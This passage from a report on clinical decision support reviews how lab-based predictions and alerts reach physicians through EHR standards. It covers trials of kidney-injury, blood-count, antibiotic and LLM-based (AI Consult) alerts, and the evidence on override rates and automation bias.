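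A card must have a summary of under 140 characters, a source and a level of urgency (info, warning or critical). It can also offer suggestions that the physician accepts with a click, and reasons to choose from when rejecting them. Two options in the standard weaken the physician's role. A service can mark one suggestion as recommended, and the EHR may then preselect it, so a list of three reasonable fluids works much like a directive. A service can also return "system actions", which the EHR may apply without showing them to anyone. A hospital that wants physicians to stay involved in decisions should turn these off for anything that affects treatment.

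HL7 recognizes that users may accept, dismiss or ignore a card, but the outcome field in its feedback message has only two values, accepted and overridden. A hospital that later checks the log of responses to find out whether the physician saw a warning may therefore find no entry for an ignored card.

SMART on FHIR is a standard for opening an outside app from the record, with the right patient already selected and access limited to the data the user may see. An app has room for the trend, the inputs and the validation studies that a physician needs for independent review. Few physicians will open an app for a patient who seems well, so it needs a score or card that leads to it. A CDS Hooks card can include a link to the app, or a request for the EHR to open it without a click.

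Patients may be able to see a prediction even if the portal does not show it. In the United States, privacy law gives patients a right to see records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them, and other federal rules limit the withholding of electronic health information. A score that influenced treatment arguably falls under both, even if it appeared only in a physician's patient list. Hospitals should therefore word every prediction assuming the patient may read it. An unexplained "30% risk of serious kidney injury" could frighten a man whose physician has already investigated and found him dehydrated.

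The best arrangement for this forecast seems to be a labelled RiskAssessment that feeds the patient list, with an app for further detail, unless the laboratory runs the model itself.

### What Stanford's integrations found

Corbin and colleagues tested their framework with twelve models that predict, when a common blood test is ordered, whether the result will be outside the normal range. They ran the models silently, on live patients but with the output hidden from clinicians, from January 11 to February 15, 2023. All twelve did worse than they had on historical data. The area under the curve fell from 0.78 to 0.75 for creatinine, from 0.79 to 0.71 for sodium and from 0.67 to 0.60 for potassium.

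The researchers suggest three causes: changes in the patients or in practice since the training data, imperfect matching between the warehouse and the live record, and data that only seemed to be available in time. The third is easy to miss because a warehouse may list a diagnosis under Monday that the physician entered on Wednesday and backdated. A model tested on the warehouse would then use information that was not available on Monday. Corbin and colleagues recommend that hospitals use the figures from a silent trial to decide whether to launch a model, and these results support that recommendation.

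The same framework also ran a more ambitious model for Heme-STAMP, a Stanford test that looks for mutations in more than 200 genes linked to blood and lymph cancers. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025) trained the model on 3,472 orders from 3,220 patients to predict whether the test would find at least one disease-causing mutation. A confident negative prediction might let a physician skip this expensive test.

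When someone placed an order, a hidden EHR alert started a script on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The script used FHIR requests to query Epic's live database for the patient's demographics, diagnoses, medications and laboratory results from the previous 14 days. The model, a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, then produced a probability, which the script stored in a separate database. The prediction used current data, but it did not appear in the record or guide the order.

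Its area under the curve was 0.77, against 0.78 for the hematologists responsible for the orders and 0.72 for another hematologist who reviewed the charts. Unlike the twelve models, it did about as well live as it had on historical data (0.76). The comparison with physicians is less certain. Kim and colleagues planned for only 100 live cases, enough to detect a gap between 0.80 and 0.60. The model's confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.87, so it may equal the specialists or be noticeably worse. All four hematologists also co-wrote the study.

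Some of the model's performance may also come from physicians' own judgment. One of its most informative inputs was a prescription for allopurinol, which physicians often give to prevent complications of leukemia and lymphoma treatment. A physician who prescribes it for that reason already suspects or knows of a cancer. The model would probably perform less well in a clinic where most allopurinol prescriptions are for gout.

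Nurses or other supporting staff usually placed the Heme-STAMP order, so a card at ordering would have reached someone other than the physician who wanted the test. The researchers had to email the hematologists for their estimates instead, which was feasible because the test takes about three weeks. Display alone had little effect. A separate set of hematologists, shown the model's estimate in cases of disagreement, changed their own figure in only 20% of those cases, and never enough to cross the 50% line.

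In another Stanford project, described in *Targeting Repetitive Laboratory Testing with Electronic Health Records-Embedded Predictive Decision Support*, Rabbani, Ma and colleagues (2023) built a SMART on FHIR app that predicts the results of repeat tests so that physicians can cancel those unlikely to add anything. They evaluated it before launch through interviews, usability tests and a simulation on past data. Thirteen of 15 physicians thought it would change what they ordered, and the simulation suggested that it could have avoided 22% of repeat chemistry panels. Both figures are expectations, and physicians may act differently on a ward than they predict in an interview. The later SmartAlert trial by Liang and colleagues tested the same idea in practice.

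On average, the physicians wanted 85% certainty before they would stop a routine repeat test, but 90% before the software alerted them. A hospital may therefore need different thresholds for different ways of showing the same model's predictions.

Predicting antibiotic resistance is another promising use. A laboratory usually needs days to grow bacteria from a specimen and test which drugs work, but a sick patient needs treatment sooner. As an example of a use that requires live data, Corbin and colleagues cite their earlier work on "personalized antibiograms", which use machine learning to guide the choice of antibiotic for each patient. A card shown when the physician signs the antibiotic order would suit such a prediction well. The prediction would need to expire once the laboratory reports the measured resistance, because it would then have no further use, and a physician who sees both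 could follow the wrong one.

### How the path fails, and how to make failures visible

Even an accurate model can give a wrong answer if something goes wrong when data is sent to it or when its prediction is sent back. Most of these failures produce no obvious error, so the hospital has to design the display and the logs to reveal them.

Missing inputs are the most common concern. If the man's earlier creatinine result is at another hospital, a model that fills gaps with typical values could treat today's 1.2 as unremarkable. Some disagreements between the Stanford gene-test model and physicians arose because the model could not read outside records or free-text notes that reported earlier mutation tests.

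Under CDS Hooks, the EHR sends an empty value ("null") if it searched for a creatinine result and found none, and omits the item if it could not or did not search. A service that cannot get the data it requires must return a 412 error instead of a card. Unless the hospital has the EHR display that error, the physician sees the same blank space as when the service has no advice to give and returns an empty list of cards. A message such as "No score: earlier creatinine unavailable" is far safer than a blank, which most people would read as low risk.

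Changed units and codes can do more damage because the model still produces a number. Many countries report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and 1.2 mg/dL is about 106 µmol/L. A model built for micromoles that receives 1.2 would process the result as if the man had almost no creatinine in his blood. HL7 requires a test code in an OBX segment but not a unit, so a message can be valid without a unit. Some designs make the error even harder to detect. Stanford's models sort each numeric value into one of five bands, so a value a hundred times too large goes into the top band.

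Changes of this sort are routine. During the Stanford gene-test study, an EHR update altered the names of medications, and the laboratory expanded the set of genes in the test. The researchers had to check that the model still worked, and it did. If a hospital's laboratory replaced its creatinine code, the request shown above would return only old results or none. The software should reject any value without the expected code and unit, and should chart the average of each input over time, as Stanford's monitoring dashboard does. A sudden jump in average creatinine across a hospital is almost always a data problem.

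The same confusion can occur in the output. HL7 caps the probability in a RiskAssessment at 100, so the number stands for a percentage. If a developer writes 0.3 for a 30% risk, the value will pass that check, and the physician may see a risk of 0.3%.

Corrections cause a different problem, even when the systems handled the original result properly. Suppose the laboratory discovers at nine o'clock that the creatinine of 1.2 came from another patient's blood and that the man's true value is 0.9. It sends a new message with status C, for correction, instead of F. In FHIR, HL7 distinguishes a "corrected" result from one "entered in error", which the laboratory withdraws. The record now shows the right creatinine, but the 30% forecast remains on the patient list, and a program that reacts only to final results will ignore the correction.

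The hospital can use the "basis" field to find every forecast that used the withdrawn creatinine, mark each one as entered in error and run the model again. Cards are harder to correct because the service cannot withdraw one after returning it. HL7 advises EHRs to remove old cards when a new hook fires, but that may not happen for hours. If the physician has already stopped a drug or given fluids because of the forecast, somebody has to tell him or her directly that it was withdrawn. The hospital could attach the withdrawn forecast to the laboratory's notice of the corrected result.

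Finally, a message may never arrive. A version 2 receiver normally sends an acknowledgement, but this shows only that the message reached the next computer, not that the result went into the right chart, that the model ran or that anybody looked. OHIE's *Report Lab Results*, a design for sending results from a laboratory system to a medical record, relies on a layer between them that keeps an audit trail and can rerun failed transactions. If a rerun delivers a creatinine result a day late, the model could start a new 48-hour forecast from an old blood sample. To prevent this, the model should count from the time in field 14 of the message, not the time of delivery.

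The best check is for the hospital to compare each day how many creatinine results the laboratory released, how many reached the EHR and how many the model scored, and to investigate any difference. The display should also show when the model last ran and which creatinine result it used. An old time next to the patient's name lets the physician see that the forecast has stopped updating, which would not be clear from a reassuring number alone.

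## When to interrupt: alert design and what trials found

A hospital can display a patient's 30% risk of kidney injury passively, in a column of the patient list, or as an interruptive alert, a window that the physician must answer before doing anything else. The passive display takes up attention only when someone looks at it, so the physician may miss it. The alert is much harder to miss, but it interrupts whatever the physician was doing, which may be writing another patient's drug order.

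Some messages work better when they don't interrupt. Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) describes an alert in a pediatric intensive care unit that reminded nurses to turn patients every two hours to prevent pressure injuries. The alert often fired before nurses had finished documenting their work. The hospital moved the reminder to the nurses' task list, where they could record each turn directly, and later switched off the alert.

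An alert can be accurate without being useful, and the trials of alerts based on laboratory results are hard to understand without this distinction.

### How many alerts are right

Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 inpatients for a condition that 50 of them (5%) have. It flags 40 of those 50 patients. It also flags 10% of the 950 patients without the condition, which makes 95 false alerts. Of the 135 alerts, 40 are correct, so the PPV is about 30%.

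Even at a specificity of 90%, most of the alerts are false, because patients without the condition outnumber those with it by 19 to one. If only 1% of patients had the condition, the same model would give eight true alerts and 99 false ones, a PPV of about 7%. A model that looked good in an intensive care unit can therefore do badly on an ordinary ward, where the condition is rarer.

Most models produce a score, and the hospital chooses how high the score must be before an alert fires. The figures below are invented, but the trade-off is typical.

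| Alert threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 98% | 30 | 19 | 20 | 61% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 40 | 95 | 10 | 30% |
| Low | 90% | 80% | 45 | 190 | 5 | 19% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches ten more cases but adds 76 false alerts, or about eight for each extra case. Lowering it from middle to low catches only five more and adds 19 false alerts for each.

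The table counts patients, but physicians can see many pop-ups for the same patient. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, logged 226,316 alerts for 6,030 patients, including silent ones that nobody saw. That is about 38 per patient, because the alert could fire whenever anyone who could write orders opened the chart. A hospital that estimates the alert burden from the number of patients flagged will badly underestimate it.

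### Whether the message could change anything

Decision theory has a test for whether information is worth having, which *DECIDE-Lab* (Allenbrand, 2026) applies to the choice of laboratory tests. Allenbrand works for Quest Diagnostics, a commercial laboratory company, and presents the paper as an application of established principles. The same reasoning works for alerts, because an alert is also information that arrives before a decision.

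The starting point is the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating:

p* = (U_TN − U_FP) / [(U_TP − U_FN) + (U_TN − U_FP)]

Each U is the value of one of four outcomes: treating a patient with the disease (TP), treating a patient without it (FP), not treating a patient with it (FN), and not treating a patient without it (TN). The numerator is the harm of treating a patient without the disease, and the other term in the denominator is the benefit of treating a patient with it. If that benefit is four times the harm, p* is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

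In the example with the middle threshold, a patient's probability of having the condition is 5% before the model runs, rises to 30% with an alert, and falls to about 1% without one. Since 30% is above the 20% treatment threshold and 5% is below it, the alert should change what the physician does. If the benefit of treatment only equalled the harm, the treatment threshold (p*) would be 50%. Neither outcome would then justify treatment, so the model wouldn't help with this decision, even though its accuracy would be unchanged.

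Allenbrand proves the general rule that a test has no value if the same action is best before the test and after every possible result, so any cost or delay makes the test a net loss. The proof uses the fact that the probabilities after each result, weighted by how often each result occurs, average to the probability before the test. A physician who would do the same thing whatever the result therefore has the same expected outcome with or without the test.

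The calculation also helps in choosing the alert threshold. If each treated case counts as a gain of 4 and each unnecessary treatment as a loss of 1, the high threshold scores 4 × 30 − 19 = 101 and the middle one 4 × 40 − 95 = 65. The low threshold scores −10, so a sensible physician would ignore its alerts. If each treated case counts as a gain of 10 instead, the middle threshold is best, with 305 against 281 for the high one and 260 for the low one. A hospital cannot set a threshold properly from accuracy figures alone, because somebody has to judge how bad a missed case is.

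Estimates of an alert's benefit can easily omit the harm of interrupting physicians and what they already know. The middle threshold gains 65 from 135 alerts, so it does net harm if each interruption does more than about half as much harm as an unnecessary treatment. If physicians had already recognized and treated 30 of the 40 true cases, the alert could help only ten patients. The resulting gain of 40 would be smaller than the harm of treating the 95 patients with false alerts.

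The original Epic sepsis model had both weaknesses. Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known outside evaluation in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of them with sepsis. At the threshold they studied, the model would have flagged 18% of all hospitalized patients, but its sensitivity was only 33% and its PPV 12%. It flagged a patient who had not received timely antibiotics in only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Most of its other correct flags were for patients physicians were already treating.

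Those figures predate Epic's 2022 overhaul of the model. Epic advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. Two hospitals that both run "the Epic sepsis model" may therefore have models that behave differently, and neither can assume its PPV matches the 2021 study's or the other hospital's.

### Kidney-injury alerts

Alerts for acute kidney injury have had more trials than most alerts based on a laboratory result. They generally use a fixed rule instead of AI, and they detect an injury that has begun instead of predicting one. In the trial by Wilson and colleagues, the alert fired when creatinine rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to 1.5 times the lowest value of the past week. The man whose creatinine went from 0.9 to 1.2 would just have met the first criterion.

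The trial ran in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven system from March 2018 to December 2019. The record system randomly assigned each patient to alerts or usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared when a physician, nurse practitioner or physician's assistant opened the chart. Agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis stopped the pop-up for that person for 48 hours. The pop-up linked to an order set of blood tests, urine tests and kidney imaging. The researchers left out intravenous fluids to include only options with minimal risk.

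The alert was almost always accurate, but it did not help patients overall. Of the 6,030 patients, 11 turned out never to have had kidney injury, all because of creatinine errors that the laboratory later corrected. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or progressed to a more severe stage of injury.

Physicians did notice the alert. They recorded the diagnosis more often (70% of patients against 63%) and ordered more intravenous fluids (38.4% against 34.8%), although the alert did not offer fluids. They called in kidney specialists no more often than before.

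Among the 765 patients at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of the usual-care group. At the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was slightly lower with alerts, but the difference could be due to chance.

Wilson and colleagues could not find a cause. They suspected that extra fluid had overloaded patients, but accounting for fluids did not change the result. Neither did accounting for drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts. They could not test the remaining explanations. The pop-ups may have distracted staff from more important care, or large hospitals may have safeguards, for instance against wrong drug doses, that small ones lack. Physicians may also have felt compelled to act, perhaps for fear of legal consequences.

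Chance could also explain the result. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data, and the finding rests on 92 deaths. However, adjusting for differences between patients reduced the relative risk of death only from 1.82 to 1.58, and the usual-care death rate matched the same hospitals' rate two years earlier. That makes it unlikely that the comparison group had unusually few deaths by chance. The researchers call the finding a hypothesis, which seems right. It doesn't show that alerts kill patients in small hospitals, but it does undermine the assumption that an informational pop-up is harmless, which was an ethics board's basis for waiving patients' consent.

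Other studies have also mostly found that alerts change care more than outcomes. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* summarizes the first randomized trial, at the University of Pennsylvania, which assigned 1,201 patients to an alert and 1,192 to usual care. The trial found no difference in creatinine, dialysis or death after seven days. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with lower mortality, but they were associated with less progression of the injury, more dialysis and more specialist consultations. More dialysis could mean that physicians caught serious cases sooner or that they treated some patients unnecessarily.

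The apparent benefit of alerts depends heavily on the type of study. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten non-randomized trials reported better outcomes for patients, while the three randomized ones suggested less benefit and possible harm. Studies that compare a hospital before and after an alert also measure the effects of every other improvement made in the meantime. A hospital that credits its alert with a fall in deaths, without a comparison group, may be crediting it with the effects of those other improvements.

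One reason for the poor results may be that the alert gave no advice about the individual patient. The Yale group addressed this in a later trial, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), in which the alert named something the physician could do. The trial enrolled 5,060 patients with kidney injury who were taking a drug that might make it worse. Physicians stopped such a drug within 24 hours in 61% of the alert group and 56% of the usual-care group, a modest effect. Death, dialysis or progression occurred in 23.1% and 25.3%, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

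An AI forecast has an advantage over all these alerts because it gives physicians information they cannot get from the creatinine result. However, as Wilson and colleagues note, no treatment has been proven to stop kidney injury. Earlier warning therefore helps little unless the physician can do something useful with the extra time.

### Alerts when the physician places an order

An alert that appears while a physician is placing an order concerns a decision the physician is already making. In trials, such alerts have had much clearer effects on what physicians do.

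SmartAlert, Stanford's tool for avoiding unnecessary repeat blood counts, is the best laboratory example of an alert that uses machine learning. Every six hours, its model predicts whether a patient's blood count will be stable, using a definition of "stable" that the team chose after interviewing 20 clinicians. If a clinician orders blood counts daily or more often for a patient whose count is predicted to be stable, an interruptive alert suggests reconsidering the order. The clinician can dismiss the alert and give a reason.

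Liang and colleagues' pilot included 9,270 admissions in eight acute care units at two hospitals, from August 15, 2024 to March 15, 2025. In the 52 hours after the alert appeared, patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts, compared with 1.82 in the comparison group, a relative reduction of 15%, or about one fewer test for every three or four alerts.

Early figures from the rollout showed a larger effect. Within 28 hours, 47% of patients whose clinicians saw the alert had another blood count, compared with 66% of those for whom it was triggered but not displayed, a relative reduction of 29%. The later figure of 15% may be smaller because physicians postponed some tests instead of dropping them. The two measures differ, however, so the reason for the gap is uncertain.

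Liang and colleagues found no adverse effect on the secondary safety outcomes, which is reassuring about common problems. But a pilot of this size could easily miss a rare one, such as a slow internal bleed that a routine blood count would have revealed.

The model's "stable" predictions were correct only about four percentage points more often than a blanket guess of "stable" would have been. In early use, 87% of them were correct, but the sensitivity and specificity reported with that figure (77% and 44%) imply that about 83% of all the blood counts were stable. The 87% also fell short of the 90% certainty that Stanford physicians had told Rabbani and colleagues they wanted before an alert. Much of SmartAlert's effect probably came from asking physicians to reconsider a standing order, and a simple rule might achieve part of it. The trial compared the alert with no alert, so it does not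 show how much the machine learning added.

Liang and colleagues learned from the project that clinicians needed help interpreting a probability, and that the team had to agree with them on what model behavior was acceptable. Their other lessons concern the interface, comments from users, the hospital's operational priorities and the process for approving the model. Clinicians often gave good reasons for dismissing alerts: a procedure was coming up, a drug was affecting the blood count, or they were monitoring a particular problem.

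A rule without AI produced a far larger effect at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Hemoglobin A1c (HbA1c) reflects average blood glucose over about the past three months, so repeating the test within 30 days seldom helps. Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine*, tested an alert that appeared when someone began to order a repeat test within that period. It displayed the recent result and its date, and removed the new order unless the clinician chose to keep it. Over three months in 2025, clinicians signed 18 orders for the 172 patients in the alert group and 104 for the 161 in the comparison group (10% versus 65%).

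Conditions strongly favored this alert. Clinicians could verify it at a glance, which they cannot do with SmartAlert's predictions. The default was to do nothing, and the alert fired about twice a day across some 1,000 beds. Of the 249 clinicians involved, 201 had only one such encounter during the trial, so they had little chance to tire of it.

Interruptive alerts also vary in strength. A "hard stop" blocks the order, whereas a "soft stop" lets the clinician continue after responding. Carpenter (2025) reports that Massachusetts General Hospital used an interruptive soft stop to reduce unnecessary orders for a blood count with a differential, which also counts each type of white cell. These tests fell by 32%, and the number that staff had to examine by hand fell by 22%. A soft stop is usually better for a prediction because the model can be wrong about a patient in ways that only the physician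 can recognize.

The INSPIRE trials applied order-time prompts to a riskier decision, which antibiotic to start before the laboratory has identified the infection. Physicians often choose extended-spectrum antibiotics, which also kill resistant bacteria, but most patients do not need them. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) describes the four trials, which covered 580,446 patients. The pneumonia and urinary infection trials ran in 59 hospitals, and the skin and abdominal infection trials ran in 92.

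When a physician ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic, software estimated the patient's risk of infection with the resistant bacteria that the drug targets. The software used decision-tree models with more than 60 variables, including earlier cultures, laboratory values on admission and how common resistant bacteria were at the hospital. If the risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard antibiotic, which the physician could override for any reason.

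This is close to a working version of the value-of-information test. The prompt appeared only if the physician was about to do something that conflicted with the estimate. No alert appeared if the patient was at low risk and the physician had already chosen a standard drug.

In the main results, published in 2024, use of extended-spectrum antibiotics during the first three days fell by 28% for pneumonia and 17% for urinary infections. Gohil and colleagues later examined the 36,861 patients with cancer and found that use fell by 17% to 27% across the four infections, although physicians might be expected to resist the advice for these patients because cancer patients often have weak immune systems. The researchers found no evidence of more transfers to intensive care or longer stays.

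The hospitals with prompts also gave physicians education and personal feedback on their prescribing, so the trials measured the combined effect of all three. The prompts alone might well have had less effect. Because the analysis of patients with cancer was secondary, it is weaker evidence than the original trials.

For the man with the rising creatinine, these results support keeping the forecast in the patient list and interrupting only if someone orders a drug that could harm his kidneys, although no trial described here has tested that exact combination.

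### AI Consult in Kenya

Large language models can comment on almost any part of a patient's care, which makes it much harder to decide when they should interrupt. The most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and an internship, so the results may not carry over to hospital physicians.

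Penda's first version of AI Consult, in 2024, gave advice when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which runs in the background using OpenAI's GPT-4o and checks the record whenever the clinician leaves one of five fields: the main complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications.

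The response is green, yellow, or red. Green means no concerns and appears as a checkmark. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge the pop-up but can then leave the decision unchanged.

Several design details came from trying versions that failed. Penda first considered running the model when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions showed nothing when the model had no concerns, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Acknowledging a red alert also triggered a new check of notes the clinician was still writing, which produced more red alerts in a loop.

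Penda set the thresholds by writing instructions and examples for the model. Missing vital signs always triggered a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Missing history details triggered too many red alerts, so Penda relaxed that rule even though the model's requests were reasonable. Once the tool was live, heavy use slowed its responses, and engineers had to bring the average response time below three seconds.

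Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had AI Consult with 49 who did not, across 15 clinics and 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. The model ran silently for the second group. Independent physicians, who did not know which group a visit belonged to, rated a sample of the records. During the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, and 10% fewer errors in choosing investigations, such as laboratory tests.

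The tool had much less effect before Penda actively promoted it. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was 4%, which chance could explain. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning still in place. Penda then made the software more reliable, appointed respected colleagues to coach others, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The figure fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

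This is good evidence that rollout matters, but the measure is flawed because the model's only input is what clinicians write. A clinician can clear a red warning by improving the notes without improving the care. Errors fell most, by 32%, in history-taking, where care and documentation are hardest to tell apart. Ranking clinicians by how often they meet the software's criteria could also encourage automation bias.

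The colors matched the physicians' ratings for diagnosis, with errors in 46% of diagnoses left in red, 35% of those in yellow and 21% of those in green. They did not match for investigations, which include laboratory tests. The error rate there was about 30% for every color, so a red warning was no more likely than a green checkmark to accompany a real error. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed with each other only moderately better than chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

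A later randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), had a more independent design and a more demanding outcome. It assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool from April to July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group.

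After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were distributed very differently across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the comparison group. Failures were rare, so even a trial of more than 9,000 patients could not rule out a modest benefit.

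Experts rated the AI group's written diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the research centers involved, announced the result under the title *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But the improvement was in the written records, and the trial found no significant differences in antibiotic prescribing or the treatment of high blood pressure.

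The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 92% of the advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice about whether to follow it was justified in only 28% of cases. Although most of the advice was good and clinicians had to acknowledge the window it appeared in, this was evidently not enough to change most decisions completely.

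### What override rates show

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts because there are so many. Hospitals usually check for it using the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians do not follow. *Project Hermes* (2026), a paper about wearable health devices, repeats a widely quoted range of 49% to 96%. The range comes from a 2009 publication on older systems, many of them for drug-interaction warnings, so the figures are weak evidence about current AI models. Override rates for more recent alerts vary just as widely and do not correspond to the alerts' effects.

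| Alert | Share not followed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat blood counts at New York University (Saxena and colleagues) | About 81% | Orders for blood counts fell by 20% |
| Repeat HbA1c tests at UCLA (Sarkisian and colleagues) | 20% at first, 10% in the end | Signed orders were 10%, against 65% without the alert |
| Red alerts in AI Consult (Agweyu and colleagues) | 23%, with another 57% followed in part | No significant change in treatment failure |

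*A Campus Wide Best Practice Advisory to Reduce Potentially Unnecessary CBCS*, by Saxena, Yang and colleagues, describes the New York alert. It fired 193,000 times, and clinicians dropped nearly 37,000 orders. The alert may well be worthwhile even though an override rate of 81% is a failure by the usual standard, because it takes a few seconds to dismiss and spares one patient in five a blood test. The team still has to find out whether quality of care suffered, and it plans to refine the criteria and the period during which the alert stays silent after firing.

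The alert may not have caused all of those 37,000 dropped orders. At UCLA, the comparison group saw no alert and still left about a third of its HbA1c orders unsigned, because people start orders and change their minds. Recorded responses to alerts can also be unreliable. In the UCLA trial, clinicians clicked "lab still needed" 34 times but never signed the order in 16 of those cases, so counting clicks alone would have overstated the number of overrides.

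An override can also be the right decision. One UCLA clinician explained an override by noting that the patient had received a pancreas transplant, which is a very good reason to measure HbA1c again. A target of no overrides at that hospital would have pushed clinicians to ignore what they knew. A low override rate can be just as misleading, since physicians who accept every suggestion without checking will have a rate of zero.

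The override rate is still useful for deciding when to investigate, especially if it rises suddenly or differs sharply between wards. The hospital then needs to read a sample of overrides and sort them into wrong alerts, redundant alerts that repeated what physicians already knew, and correct alerts that physicians wrongly dismissed. A better threshold helps with wrong alerts, and redundant ones are usually best displayed passively or removed. If physicians are dismissing correct advice, the problem may be timing, trust or fatigue.

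Fixing the data behind an alert can do more than adjusting its threshold. At one hospital described by the Children's Hospital Association, a lead screening alert relied on procedure orders instead of laboratory values and missed tests done at the bedside. It could therefore prompt staff to screen children who already had a result, so the hospital rewrote it. The hospital also moved sedation targets from the medication workflow to the admission orders, so that staff set them once. These changes helped halve the number of alerts, although this does not prove that patients were better off.

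Penda's experience suggests that coaching and feedback can make clinicians respond more often to the alerts that remain. It makes sense to review the alerts before coaching staff, because getting clinicians to act on bad advice would be worse than letting them ignore it.

The most informative check is a silent comparison group like those at Yale, Stanford and UCLA. The software randomly shows each alert or only logs it, and the hospital compares what happens to the two groups of patients. This shows what physicians would have done without the alert, which an override rate cannot show. Ordinary hospitals can do this too. Epic now offers basic randomization as a standard feature, and UCLA needed about 340 hours of staff time to install a more elaborate version and run its first trial.

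## Independent review: whether physicians catch wrong recommendations

A silent comparison group shows whether an alert changes care. It does not show whether physicians can tell good advice from bad, and the safety case for a physician in the loop depends on that. The argument is that a wrong recommendation will do little harm because the physician will stop it. For this to work, four things have to be true:

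1. The physician notices the recommendation.
2. The physician has the time and information to judge it.
3. The physician judges better than the model in the cases where the model is wrong.
4. The physician acts on that judgment.

If any one of these fails, the error gets through. If each held 80% of the time when the ones before it held, physicians would stop only 41% of wrong recommendations (0.8⁴). The premise about judgment requires the physician to be right about the patients the model gets wrong, which overall accuracy does not measure. A physician who is less accurate than the model but errs on different patients can be a better check than a more accurate one who misjudges mostly the same patients as the model.

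Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. A physician may follow wrong advice, for example by stopping a drug the patient needs because the software recommends it. Or the physician may miss a problem the software did not flag, for example by passing over a creatinine of 1.2 because the risk column shows a low number. The opposite failure is under-reliance, or ignoring correct advice. A physician who dismissed every alert unread would be free of automation bias but would get nothing from the software, so a useful study has to measure both automation bias and under-reliance.

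Almost none of the evidence comes from laboratory medicine. The experiments with wrong advice described below used written cases, medical images or questions about skin disease. The studies closest to laboratory medicine are Stanford's gene-test study and the AI Consult studies in Kenya, but researchers did not plant errors in any of them to see who would catch them.

### Noticing the error

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one corrected all four, yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

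According to Epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. The two sets of figures imply that in between a fifth and a third of cases, a physician edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital therefore cannot treat an edit in its logs as proof that somebody checked the content. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the study does not show how many errors they would have made writing on their own.

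In the survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, health professionals who used generative AI said they verified, on average, 70% of the text it drafted for them. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had already encountered errors checked more. Incomplete checking may be partly sensible, since an experienced user can skim the safe passages and concentrate on the risky ones, but the survey cannot distinguish this from complacency.

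AI errors are even harder to catch when the AI misses something and shows no prompt. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. They read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop in ordinary screening could be much smaller.

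The same thing could happen with a passive display of laboratory predictions. If the man's row on the patient list showed a 3% risk of kidney injury, a physician might be less likely to look into his rising creatinine than if the list had no risk column. No study cited here has tested this.

### Time and information

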